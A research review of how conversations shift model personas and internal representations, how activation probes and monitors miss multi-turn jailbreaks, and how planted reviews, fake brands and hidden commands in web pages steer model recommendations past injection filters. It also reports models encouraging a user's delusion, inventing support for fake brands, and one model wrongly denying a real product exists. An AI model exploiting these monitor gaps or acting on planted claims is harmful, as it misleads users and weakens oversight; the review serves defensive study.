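In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a direction for measuring how far a model is from its default persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and jester. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. An AI judge removed the answers where the model hadn't taken on the role, and they averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role. They also had each model answer the same questions in its default persona.

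The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default persona minus the average activation for the fully played roles. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its default.

The researchers also applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the role vectors alone. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as reviewer and analyst, with the default persona near the reviewer and analyst end. The direction was also similar to the Assistant Axis. The distinction between the default persona and other characters therefore seems to be a major one in these models, rather than a result of what the researchers chose to subtract.

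Pushing activations along the axis changed the model's behavior, which shows that the axis has some causal influence, though other directions might work as well. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the default and told it to play an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo, whereas without the push it said it was a language model. Pushing toward the default made persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character who would comply, less successful. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction for the Assistant.

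### Drift without a jailbreak

Lu and colleagues then used the axis to follow 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, and no conversation included a jailbreak attempt.

Coding and writing conversations kept the models near their default persona. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models well away from it, whichever model played the user. The tested models had no system prompt, so the drift can't come from a system prompt losing its influence.

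On average, the model appears to slide slowly along the axis. To find out what drove this movement, the researchers converted each user message into numbers that represent its meaning and used them to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

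Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message. Messages were poor predictors of how far the model moved, which counts against the idea that each one simply pushes it a little further from its previous position. The average could still fall gradually, because a distressed user's messages may become more emotional from one turn to the next, with the model responding to each as it comes.

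The result has two weaknesses. The messages came from all four domains, so a predictor could do fairly well by recognizing only the topic. The latest message also partly depends on the earlier conversation, since a user who receives an intimate reply may write a more intimate message. A cleaner test would send the same message at different points in many conversations. In the adversarial conversations that Salmani and Lewis studied, the replies kept getting worse after the user's messages had become milder, which suggests that history can matter more than this result indicates.

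In one case study by Lu and colleagues, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

### Does distance from the default predict harm?

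Lu and colleagues tested this separately in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, a system prompt assigned the model one of the 275 roles, and the model answered one of ten harmless questions. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

A correlation of that size accounts for 15–27% of the variation, so distance from the default predicts harm only weakly on its own. Angel and demon personas lie about equally far from the default, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. A high projection is more informative, because replies near the default end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The test also used system prompt instructions to change the persona, so it doesn't show how well the axis would predict harm after a model drifts in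 a conversation about someone's troubles.

### Activation capping

If drifting away from the default makes harm more likely, preventing the drift might help. *Activation capping* sets a floor, τ, for the projection on the Assistant Axis and corrects the activations whenever they fall below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1, the projection is 2 and the floor is 5. Then min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, so the formula adds 3v to the activations and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) is 0 and nothing changes. Constant steering would instead change the activations at every token, even when the model is already behaving normally.

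Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of floors and layers in Qwen and Llama. The best combinations corrected 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary for general readers.

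Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time in the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly 26–35%. The researchers chose the settings by comparing results on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, which probably makes the figures slightly optimistic. None of the four benchmarks measured creative writing or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave its default persona.

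The evidence for drift without a jailbreak is a few replayed conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's delusion that they had awakened the model, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. When the same user messages were replayed with capping on, Qwen hedged and Llama recognized the user's distress. These cases show that capping can work in such conversations, but not how often it would.

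### When "factual" changes sides

The Assistant Axis comes from answers to separate questions, but Lu and colleagues applied it to whole conversations. This works only if the direction keeps the same meaning as the context grows. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested whether directions that represent factual and ethical answers do so, mainly in Gemma 3 27B (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026).

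The researchers wrote yes/no questions with known answers and recorded the model's activations as it processed each possible answer. They trained a linear probe to separate the factual answers from the non-factual ones. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual answer, then added up these differences to get a margin. If the factual answer scores 3 and the non-factual answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means the probe now tends to rate the non-factual answers as more factual.

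The first test was a short conversation in which the user announced an "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers. The margin turned negative, and so did the margin for a similar "ethics" direction. But the probe may have learned to recognize the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new factuality probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to work in both contexts. They did not repeat this for ethics, so the evidence on ethics comes only from a conversation in which the user explicitly told the model to reverse its answers.

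The new probe still flipped in other conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model taught the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end of each, the probe scored wrong answers to questions about that topic as more factual than right ones. Its scores for general questions, such as whether sound travels through empty space, stayed roughly the same.

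The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. Testing a monitor's probe on general facts during the conversation would therefore reveal no problem.

Most of these conversations were scripts that Gemma hadn't written, and replaying them was enough to cause the flip. A conversation that Gemma took part in had a similar effect. When the script was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the reading switched back and forth with each speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues take this to mean that the model is playing a role and has not lost or replaced what it knows. The theory of context as evidence makes a similar prediction, since a conversation is better evidence of which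 character should speak next than a story is.

The flip also affects steering. In an empty context, pushing Gemma's activations along one direction made the model more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer no. The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation, so a developer can't assume either outcome without testing. The study covers few conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change.

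### Has the direction moved, or did the probe measure something else?

An ordinary document can change how a model represents truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for a false completion from those for a true one, once with a relevant text in the context and once without it, and measured the angle between the two vectors. The vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers and most similar in the middle layers, though never identical. Texts that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than texts that agreed.

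If the difference between true and false turns by an angle θ, a fixed probe detects only cos θ of the original signal. At 60 degrees half the signal remains, at 90 degrees none does, and beyond that the reading reverses. A moderate turn may not reduce accuracy much. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests were about as accurate on successors of the model they came from, even though the direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. At 35 degrees, 82% of the signal remains.

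A probe's reading can also reverse even though the model has lost no information about the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game in which the model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that measures the answer the model should give will look like a truth detector whose reading has reversed.

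Jayabahu scored the probes by how often they ranked a case where the bit was 1 above a case where it was 0. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfect reversal. In a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006, but one trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the true bit, but the prompt had stated it, so the second probe may have been reading a stored copy.

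This explanation fits the first test by Lampinen and colleagues well, but it fits the later ones less well because training on opposite day separates the true answer from the prescribed one, much as Jayabahu recommends. The later probe could still be measuring something else, such as what the current character would say. Jayabahu's own probes had a similar problem. A direction trained on both allies and rivals fell to 0.282 in a version of the game where the model had to infer the bit.

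Retraining a probe for each situation can also create an apparent change in the model. With one system prompt, a probe that Jayabahu had retrained for that prompt scored 0.080 on rivals, while a fixed probe from another prompt scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both were perfect on allies. Adarsh and colleagues calculated new vectors for each context, which might explain part of the rotation they found. Lampinen and colleagues kept their probe fixed, so retraining can't explain the flips.

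*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives another example of a probe whose meaning is uncertain. Tran trained the probe to separate right from wrong first answers, then kept it fixed while the user continued the conversation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when the model repeated a wrong one, so it seemed to track whether an answer would last rather than whether it was true. The pattern didn't hold on new questions in four other models, so it may be particular to Qwen.

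### Harmful replies that look benign

For a safety monitor, the most direct question is whether the model still represents harmful content internally as harmful after a long, gentle buildup. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) examined five successful Crescendo conversations, in which mild requests gradually led to a harmful reply. It used Llama-3-8B and a version of that model with extra training against jailbreaks.

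Researchers trained probes on harmful and benign single exchanges, and the probes classified new single exchanges with 99.7% and 99.9% accuracy. They then gave each model the final harmful reply from a Crescendo conversation, preceded by varying amounts of the earlier conversation. The reply stayed the same, so any difference in the probes' readings had to come from the context.

The probes classified a smaller share of the reply as harmful as the model was given more of the preceding conversation. Adding just one earlier exchange usually reduced the share sharply, and replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same content raised it again. The probes' classification of a harmful reply therefore depends heavily on how the conversation led to it.

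The model's own earlier replies were not always responsible for the steering. Hiding them made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others. Putting the whole history into a single user message made almost no difference, so these models didn't treat text marked as their own as special. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, copied reckless answers only when the prompt presented them as the assistant's own.

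Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may measure some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from five conversations and two closely related small models. But whatever the probes measure, a monitor that relied on them would miss much of the harmful content.

Other attacks may be easier to detect. *TrajGuard* (2026) found that a model's activations often looked benign at the end of a jailbreak prompt, then moved toward the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. A monitor that keeps checking during the answer is more likely to catch those attacks than one that checks only the prompt. The probes in the Crescendo conversations were already reading the answer itself.

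### How well activation monitors work

The best evidence on practical monitors comes from Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the monitors Google now uses in Gemini. The table shows the share of attacks each method missed and the share of harmless multi-turn conversations about security it wrongly flagged.

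| Method | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

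The first probe fails on long inputs because it averages its score over the whole context, and one malicious request barely changes the average of hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The rolling-window probe scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score, which solved most of the problem without any training on long inputs.

The rolling-window probe missed about three times as many multi-turn attacks as short attacks, even though its training included multi-turn examples. The running-average probe caught nearly all the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. Sending uncertain cases to a language model works better than using the probe alone, and only about 8% of cases need this second check.

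These attacks all contain an openly malicious request at some point. A planted review or a biased reading list need not contain one, so a probe for harmful requests would have nothing to detect. Probes also react to words that merely sound dangerous. On a new set of prompts, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts with such words, and a cutoff chosen on one dataset didn't work on another.

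Activations may still be useful after a probe fails. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for correct answers often failed on a new kind of task, while probes trained on that task still worked. The activations still contained information about correctness, but the relation between the two had changed. A developer could therefore test a monitor on labeled examples from late in long conversations, about the topics under discussion, and retrain it where it fails. Those examples are hard to get because somebody has to recognize a successful manipulation before labeling it.

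## Experiments with retrieved documents and reviews

An outsider can post a review that a model may later read when it searches the web. This is much easier than adding turns to someone else's conversation or rewriting an agent's record of its own actions, which outsiders can rarely do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test how often such text determines what a model recommends, and whether a factual claim works better than a command.

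### How a document reaches a model

A model with a search tool writes a query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of results. Each result has an address, a title, a snippet (the short summary under the link) and sometimes the text of the page. All of this goes into the context, and the model then searches again or writes its answer. A fetch tool adds the text of one page, and an AI browser adds whatever page the user has open.

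The added text can include things that human visitors don't normally see. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) examined 110 web pages as Anthropic's fetch tool delivers them. Of these, 101 contained metadata lines and 96 contained the hidden descriptions that web authors attach to images.

Many web pages that a search retrieves are on sites where anyone with an account can post. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected the first ten usable search results for each of 225 Chinese-language product queries. Such sites, including forums and blogs, made up 23% of all the results but 52% of the top-ranked results.

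Deep-research systems, which run many searches and write a long report, also tend to retrieve the same pages for related questions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that one such system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An attacker therefore doesn't need to guess a user's exact question.

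A claim in the context can decide the answer because the user has asked the model to choose based on the evidence. Suppose a traveler wants a surf school, and the page lists three that the model has no prior information about. The model has no other reason to prefer any of them, so a few sentences about broken boards at one school can determine which it recommends.

### A false safety warning

Zendel and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this. They wrote 50 requests for each of ten kinds of travel service, including scuba centers, taxi drivers and boutique wineries. For each kind of service, they assembled one page of reviews and listings, a few thousand tokens long, and gave it to the model with each request. The attacker was promoting an invented provider called LocalGems and had written a quarter of the reviews on the page.

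Every planted review followed the same outline: the writer introduced themselves, made a claim, used it to present LocalGems as the better option, and recommended LocalGems. Only the claim differed:

- **Safety:** a competitor had put customers in danger and tried to hide it.
- **Authority:** an official body had endorsed LocalGems.
- **Attribute:** the writer had compared the providers and found LocalGems better on specific points, such as the guide's expertise.

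All of the reviews addressed other travelers, not the model.

The researchers also filled the attacker's slots with other kinds of text, to find out what the hazard added:

| Text in the attacker's slots | Queries on which the model chose LocalGems |
|---|---|
| A command to the model | 66.0% |
| A false safety hazard | 60.4% |
| A complaint of ethical misconduct | 8.2% |
| A friendly review with no complaint | 6.8% |
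| Nothing planted | 0.7% |

The false hazard worked nearly as well as the command and far better than the misconduct complaint. The rows don't all cover the same models, though. Only three models received the friendly review or the untouched page, and four received the misconduct complaint and the command. The hazard rate was probably measured on those same four, because their results average 61.6%, while all six models average 66.0%. On each of the four, the hazard beat the misconduct complaint by 22.8 to 84.4 percentage points, so the mix of models can't explain the difference.

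Here are the success rates for each model:

| Model | Safety | Attribute | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

DeepSeek R1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same figures in two of the columns, which is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error.

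Zendel and colleagues argue that the attack uses a model's own harm avoidance against the user. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 fit this well, since warnings swayed it more than endorsements and comparisons, which mostly failed. But for four of the other models, a detailed comparison worked better than a hazard. Most models therefore seem to be swayed by any specific reason to prefer one provider, whether or not it concerns safety. It is less clear why the misconduct complaint failed, but the models may have treated a firm's ethics as less relevant to the request than its safety or quality.

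The averages also combine services with very different rates. In a separate run on jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose LocalGems 52.7% of the time. If the two runs are comparable, it chose LocalGems only about 10% of the time for the other seven services.

Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each answer named LocalGems as the main or only recommendation. Llama was also one of the tested models, but the question is easy, and a person who relabeled 100 answers agreed with it on 90% of them. Errors on that scale couldn't produce the difference between 8% and 60%.

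### Elimination and comparison

A model can choose LocalGems either by eliminating the other providers as unsafe or by keeping all the providers and ranking LocalGems first. According to the judge, elimination accounted for 97–99% of the successful safety attacks on four models and 70–75% on the other two. It accounted for at most 64% of the successful attacks that used authority claims and at most 28% of those that used attribute claims.

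These figures are weaker evidence than the success rates. The human and the AI judge agreed only moderately on how the model had reached its choice (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The definition of elimination also favors the result, because it covers only cases where the model rejected a competitor over a hazard, such as an accident or a missing license, and a review that praised a guide's expertise gave the model no hazard to cite.

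There is better evidence that elimination matters for the safety attack. When Zendel and colleagues told three models to find independent corroboration before rejecting a provider as unsafe, the models still mentioned the hazard in nearly every answer but rarely chose LocalGems.

### Filters, browsers and retrievers

Companies often screen incoming text with a detector trained to recognize injected commands. Zendel and colleagues ran their reviews through two of these, ProtectAI's classifier and Lakera Guard:

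| Text | Passed by ProtectAI | Passed by Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reviews | 100% | 92% |
| False safety hazards | 100% | 78% |
| Commands to the model | 54% | 16% |

The estimated success rate behind a filter is the pass rate multiplied by the success rate without a filter. For the safety reviews, this gives 60.4% behind ProtectAI and 47.1% behind Lakera Guard, compared with 35.7% and 10.6% for the commands.

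This multiplication assumes that the attack gets only one chance to pass. If an attacker posts eight commands, each with an independent 16% chance of passing, at least one will get through 75% of the time. The advantage of false hazards over commands may therefore be smaller than estimated. Even so, ProtectAI's classifier detected none of the false hazards.

The researchers next put a page with planted reviews online and asked four AI browsers for a recommendation, 20 times for each type of attack. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose LocalGems every time after reading the safety reviews and 20% of the time after the commands. The rates were 60% and 0% for Perplexity's Comet, and 20% and 0% for OpenAI's Codex browser. Brave's assistant chose LocalGems every time after both.

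This shows that the attack can work in finished products that have their own prompts and safeguards. However, the test used only one page, with no friendly or untouched version for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the hazard mattered. The difference for the Codex browser, four successes against none, could also be due to chance.

An AI browser reads the whole page, but many other systems first use a retriever to select documents. In a test on taxi drivers and jeep tours, the retriever searched nine or ten pages of reviews, two of which contained planted warnings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then answered from the pages it returned. One retriever matched keywords and the other compared meanings:

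| Retriever | Pages returned | Queries that retrieved a planted page | Queries on which Gemini chose LocalGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1 | 59% | 30% |
| Keywords | 3 | 89% | 57% |
| Keywords | 5 | 98% | 50% |
| Meaning | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Meaning | 3 | 5% | 1% |
| Meaning | 5 | 70% | 31% |

When the researchers gave Gemini the original page directly, it chose LocalGems 98% of the time. Part of the drop came from the retriever missing the planted pages. But even when the retriever found one, Gemini chose LocalGems only 49–66% of the time in the settings with enough cases to measure. Zendel and colleagues attribute this to the clean pages retrieved with it, but those can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was only 62% when the keyword retriever returned a single page.

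The main experiment can look unrealistic because the attacker wrote a quarter of the reviews. To test whether a smaller share would work, the researchers expanded the jeep-tour page to 120 reviews. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with four planted reviews and 78% with 32, so the attacker doesn't need to write a large share of the page. This test covered only two models, and the success rate on one of them, Gemini, was already close to 100%. On Grok, the rate was 52% with four planted reviews and 64% with 32. Fake upvotes made little difference, and moving the planted reviews away from the top of the page lowered success by at most 9.8 points.

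### Claims against commands

Zendel and colleagues found that claims and commands worked about equally well without a filter. Other comparisons have had conflicting results about which is stronger, and the results depend heavily on the model.

The most closely matched comparison of commands and false evidence comes from Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They hid text in the code of a web page, where a search agent could read it but a human visitor would not see it. The text was either a command or false evidence written in the third person, and the visible page and the hiding places were the same for both. Across 13 models, the command got the attacker's product recommended in 0.3% of cases and the false evidence in 2.4%. Most models ignored both, and the gap came largely from a few, above all Gemini 3 Flash, which recommended the product in one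 of 44 cases after the command and eight of 44 after the evidence.

Caville and colleagues built a method called SIREN to compare many ways of editing a page. They saved the pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 had found for a request such as the top five restaurants in a city. They gave the model these pages again in the same order, with one edited to promote a real business. An attacking model revised the edit up to 20 times, using the business's latest rank as feedback.

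Their measure, normalized rank gain, is

gain = (r₀ − r*) / (L − 1)

where L is the length of the requested list, r₀ is the rank before the edit and r* is the best rank in any attempt. A business missing from the list gets rank L + 1, and the gain can't exceed 1. In a list of five, a business that rises from unlisted to third place scores (6 − 3)/4 = 0.75.

| Where the text was | Claims | Commands |
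|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 0.958 (12 trials) | 0.208 (12 trials) |
| Link or image attributes | 0.562 (8 trials) | 0.146 (12 trials) |
| The same attributes, encoded | 0.500 (4 trials) | 0.375 (8 trials) |

The difference for visible text is large, but each group of 12 trials covers only three techniques, each tried with two requests on two models. Both models were from Anthropic, which trains its models to treat instructions in documents as information, so the study provides little evidence about other developers' models.

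The gains also come from the best of up to 20 attempts. The business reached first place on the first attempt in 10% of the 124 trials and within 20 attempts in 50%. It never came first in 160 answers based on the unedited pages, so luck doesn't explain these results. When Caville and colleagues repeated the successful edits in new sessions, the edits worked 94% of the time on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet.

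In one of these trials, different claims about a tour operator changed where Sonnet ranked it. General praise earned it only an honorable mention. An invented rating and review count, in the same format as its rivals' figures, moved it to second place. Repeating the claim across many links removed the operator from the list, and going back to a more selective version put it first. Sonnet wrote that the business "markets itself as" top-rated when ranking it second, but stated the invented figures as fact when ranking it first.

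A study of wireless earbuds shows how much the developer matters. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 Korean documents about earbuds and altered one of the four about a little-known brand. One version added an emotional story, a false ranking and signs of being up to date. The other added a command. The table gives the share of trials in which the brand's product was among the model's top two recommendations:

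| Model | Unaltered | Persuasive claims | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 24% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% |

Claims helped the brand more than commands did on the Claude models, but commands helped it more on GPT-4o mini. With 50 to 100 trials per cell, the smaller changes could be due to chance, including the effect of claims on GPT-4o mini and Opus. Three GPT-5 models also favored the brand more after a command, in tests where the altered document was about three times as long.

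The command made Sonnet and Opus less likely to recommend the brand. The effect extended to the brand's other documents. Opus recommended the brand 28% of the time when Paeng removed the altered document altogether, but never when the document stayed and contained both the command and the persuasive claims.

A firm could therefore damage a rival by planting a command in text about the rival's product. The model doesn't obey the command, but seems to treat it as evidence against the brand. Opus's explanations didn't reveal this. When Paeng had it check every document for injected commands, it found the command in every trial and wrote in 96% of them that it would judge the product on its merits. But it recommended the product only 4% of the time, compared with 72% when it reasoned step by step about clean documents.

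An earlier simulation found that commands were the greater danger for weaker models. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents bought from restaurants and contractors whose descriptions contained commands, fake awards, invented popularity or warnings about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several, and commands often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business. The warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants appeared in a restaurant's own description, so a buyer had an obvious reason to distrust them. By contrast, the reviews in the study by Zendel and colleagues appeared to come from customers with nothing to gain.

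These experiments suggest that some developers have made their models much better at resisting commands, but that claims can still sway those models. They don't show that claims are inherently more persuasive than commands.

### How little text is enough

Luo and Chen tested whether search results could lead a model to recommend a brand that doesn't exist. They took real pages and replaced the most prominent brand with an invented one, leaving everything else unchanged. They counted a model as fooled if the invented brand appeared anywhere in its answer.

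Replacing the brand on the top three of ten pages fooled the 12 models between 13.3% and 73.8% of the time. In a smaller test, a single altered page in first place fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time. In any lower position, the same page fooled the models 1–4% of the time. Pages that anyone can write on were also most common in first place.

The altered pages kept real customers' praise for a real product, which makes them more convincing than most fake reviews. Just adding a paragraph about the invented brand had less effect on average. On the other hand, the single-page test used phones, appliances and electronics, the products on which the models were hardest to fool. With three altered pages, the models recommended the invented brand in 23% of cases for phones and computers, but 82% for restaurants and other dining.

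The models' prior knowledge probably explains much of this difference. Without any documents, the models largely agreed on which phones to recommend but not on which restaurants. Across the 15 product categories, attacks tended to be more successful where the models agreed less (a correlation of −0.65). Many of these studies use invented providers, which is therefore less artificial than it seems when the real competitors are also obscure, but the results shouldn't be applied directly to famous brands.

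When Luo and Chen turned reasoning on in two models, the models were fooled more often, by 18 and 9 percentage points. Fooled models also tended to invent support for the brand, such as frequent recommendations in online communities, which none of the altered pages mentioned.

Even less planted text can steer a research report. Zhang and colleagues added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to one page that anyone could edit. They tested three open research systems, all running on GPT-4o mini. When a system retrieved the page, the invented product or business appeared in 38–51% of its reports. Across all runs, including those that never retrieved the page, the rate was 22–37%.

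They also added about 130 words to full Reddit threads, where the planted text made up 0.5–4% of the retrieved text. When the system retrieved the planted text, its report still named the entity 30–53% of the time. However, a long report can list many options, so getting a mention is easier than becoming the single recommendation, as Zendel and colleagues required. GPT-4o mini is also an old model, and newer ones may be more selective.

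The number of apparent sources matters more than the amount of text. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with one, two or three planted sources that seemed independent, such as a news site and a forum. It recommended the attacker's product in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases, respectively. Extra copies of the same source had almost no effect. A model that treats context as evidence should behave this way, because a copy contains no new information.

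The second source added about 0.7 to the log-odds and the third about 1.0, with no sign of diminishing returns over this small range. The change was gradual across all the queries, but the recommendation on any one query may have flipped at a particular source.

An attack can also change an answer without securing a recommendation. Chen and colleagues had an AI judge score how far each answer moved toward the attacker's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their strongest attack combined a fake authority with other pages that cited it. When it failed, 15% of answers had still moved by at least 0.3 from an answer based on clean results. The figure for hidden commands was about 2.5%, which is a rough estimate of how often answers move that much by chance.

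### Whether heeding a warning is an error

In the experiments by Zendel and colleagues, the model was wrong about the facts, but avoiding the accused provider may still have been reasonable. Suppose a serious accident would be 100 times as bad for a traveler as settling for a slightly worse driver. It then makes sense to avoid the accused driver if the accusation has more than a 1% chance of being true. Many people would do the same after reading several recent reports of danger.

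Choosing LocalGems is harder to defend, because the reviewers who recommended it were the same ones who accused its competitors. A careful agent could avoid the accused provider without trusting its accusers' recommendation, either by picking a third provider or by telling the user that it couldn't confirm the reports. In the published example, the older reviews were overwhelmingly positive and the bad ones were all recent. DeepSeek V4 Flash took this as a sign that the provider had become unsafe, although a coordinated attack would produce the same pattern.

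The experiment included no genuine hazards, so it can't show whether a model that resisted the false warnings would have heeded a true one. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that, under their corroboration rule, a genuine warning from a single customer would also have to wait until other evidence supported it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved this trade-off for claims an agent can't check.

In the main tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, but it could also be too suspicious of real products. They asked it ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, using ordinary search results with nothing planted. It gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it wrongly denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten usefully, but when three planted pages described a nonexistent add-on, it gave the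 user the install command every time. Claude was less suspicious when the stakes were lower. In four versions where the add-on could only read information, and not book or pay for anything, Claude no longer denied that OpenClaw was real, but three of its four answers were still useless.

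## Evidence from real use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the context themselves or arranged it for a test. In ordinary use, context builds up from whatever people are doing. The best controlled evidence about such context comes from *ContextEcho*, a benchmark first released in May 2026 that replays real coding sessions. Evidence about finished products comes mainly from company statements, journalists and groups that monitor propaganda.

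### Replaying real sessions

Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, two tools in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code. The sessions range from 28 to 2,484 user turns. Most are for software projects, and a few are for research or writing.

The researchers use a method they call *snapshot-then-probe*. They copy the context at some point in the session, add an unrelated question to the copy, record the model's answer and throw the copy away. This lets them measure the same session at many points without the questions affecting the rest of the session or later measurements.

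The main questions are about the model itself, such as what its favorite programming language is or whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaims any preference gets a 3, and one that simply names Python gets a 0. As a control, the researchers also ask each question after mock Latin filler with the same length and turn structure as the real session. The *drift gap* is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

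They tested 23 models from ten organizations on one session of 9,643 steps, where a step is one message from the user or the model. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. Neither the developer nor whether the model reasons before answering predicted the size of the gap well.

Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, which the researchers regard as an important unexplained exception. But it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already stating preferences freely and its score had little room to fall. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of stability, scoring 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the session.

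The session came from a Claude model, so most of the 23 models were continuing a record that another model had written. The experiment shows that such a record can change a model's manner, but not how far each model would drift in a session of its own.

### Early drift that levels off

To find out when the drift begins, the researchers measured four models at closely spaced points early in the session. These are some of the gaps:

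| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

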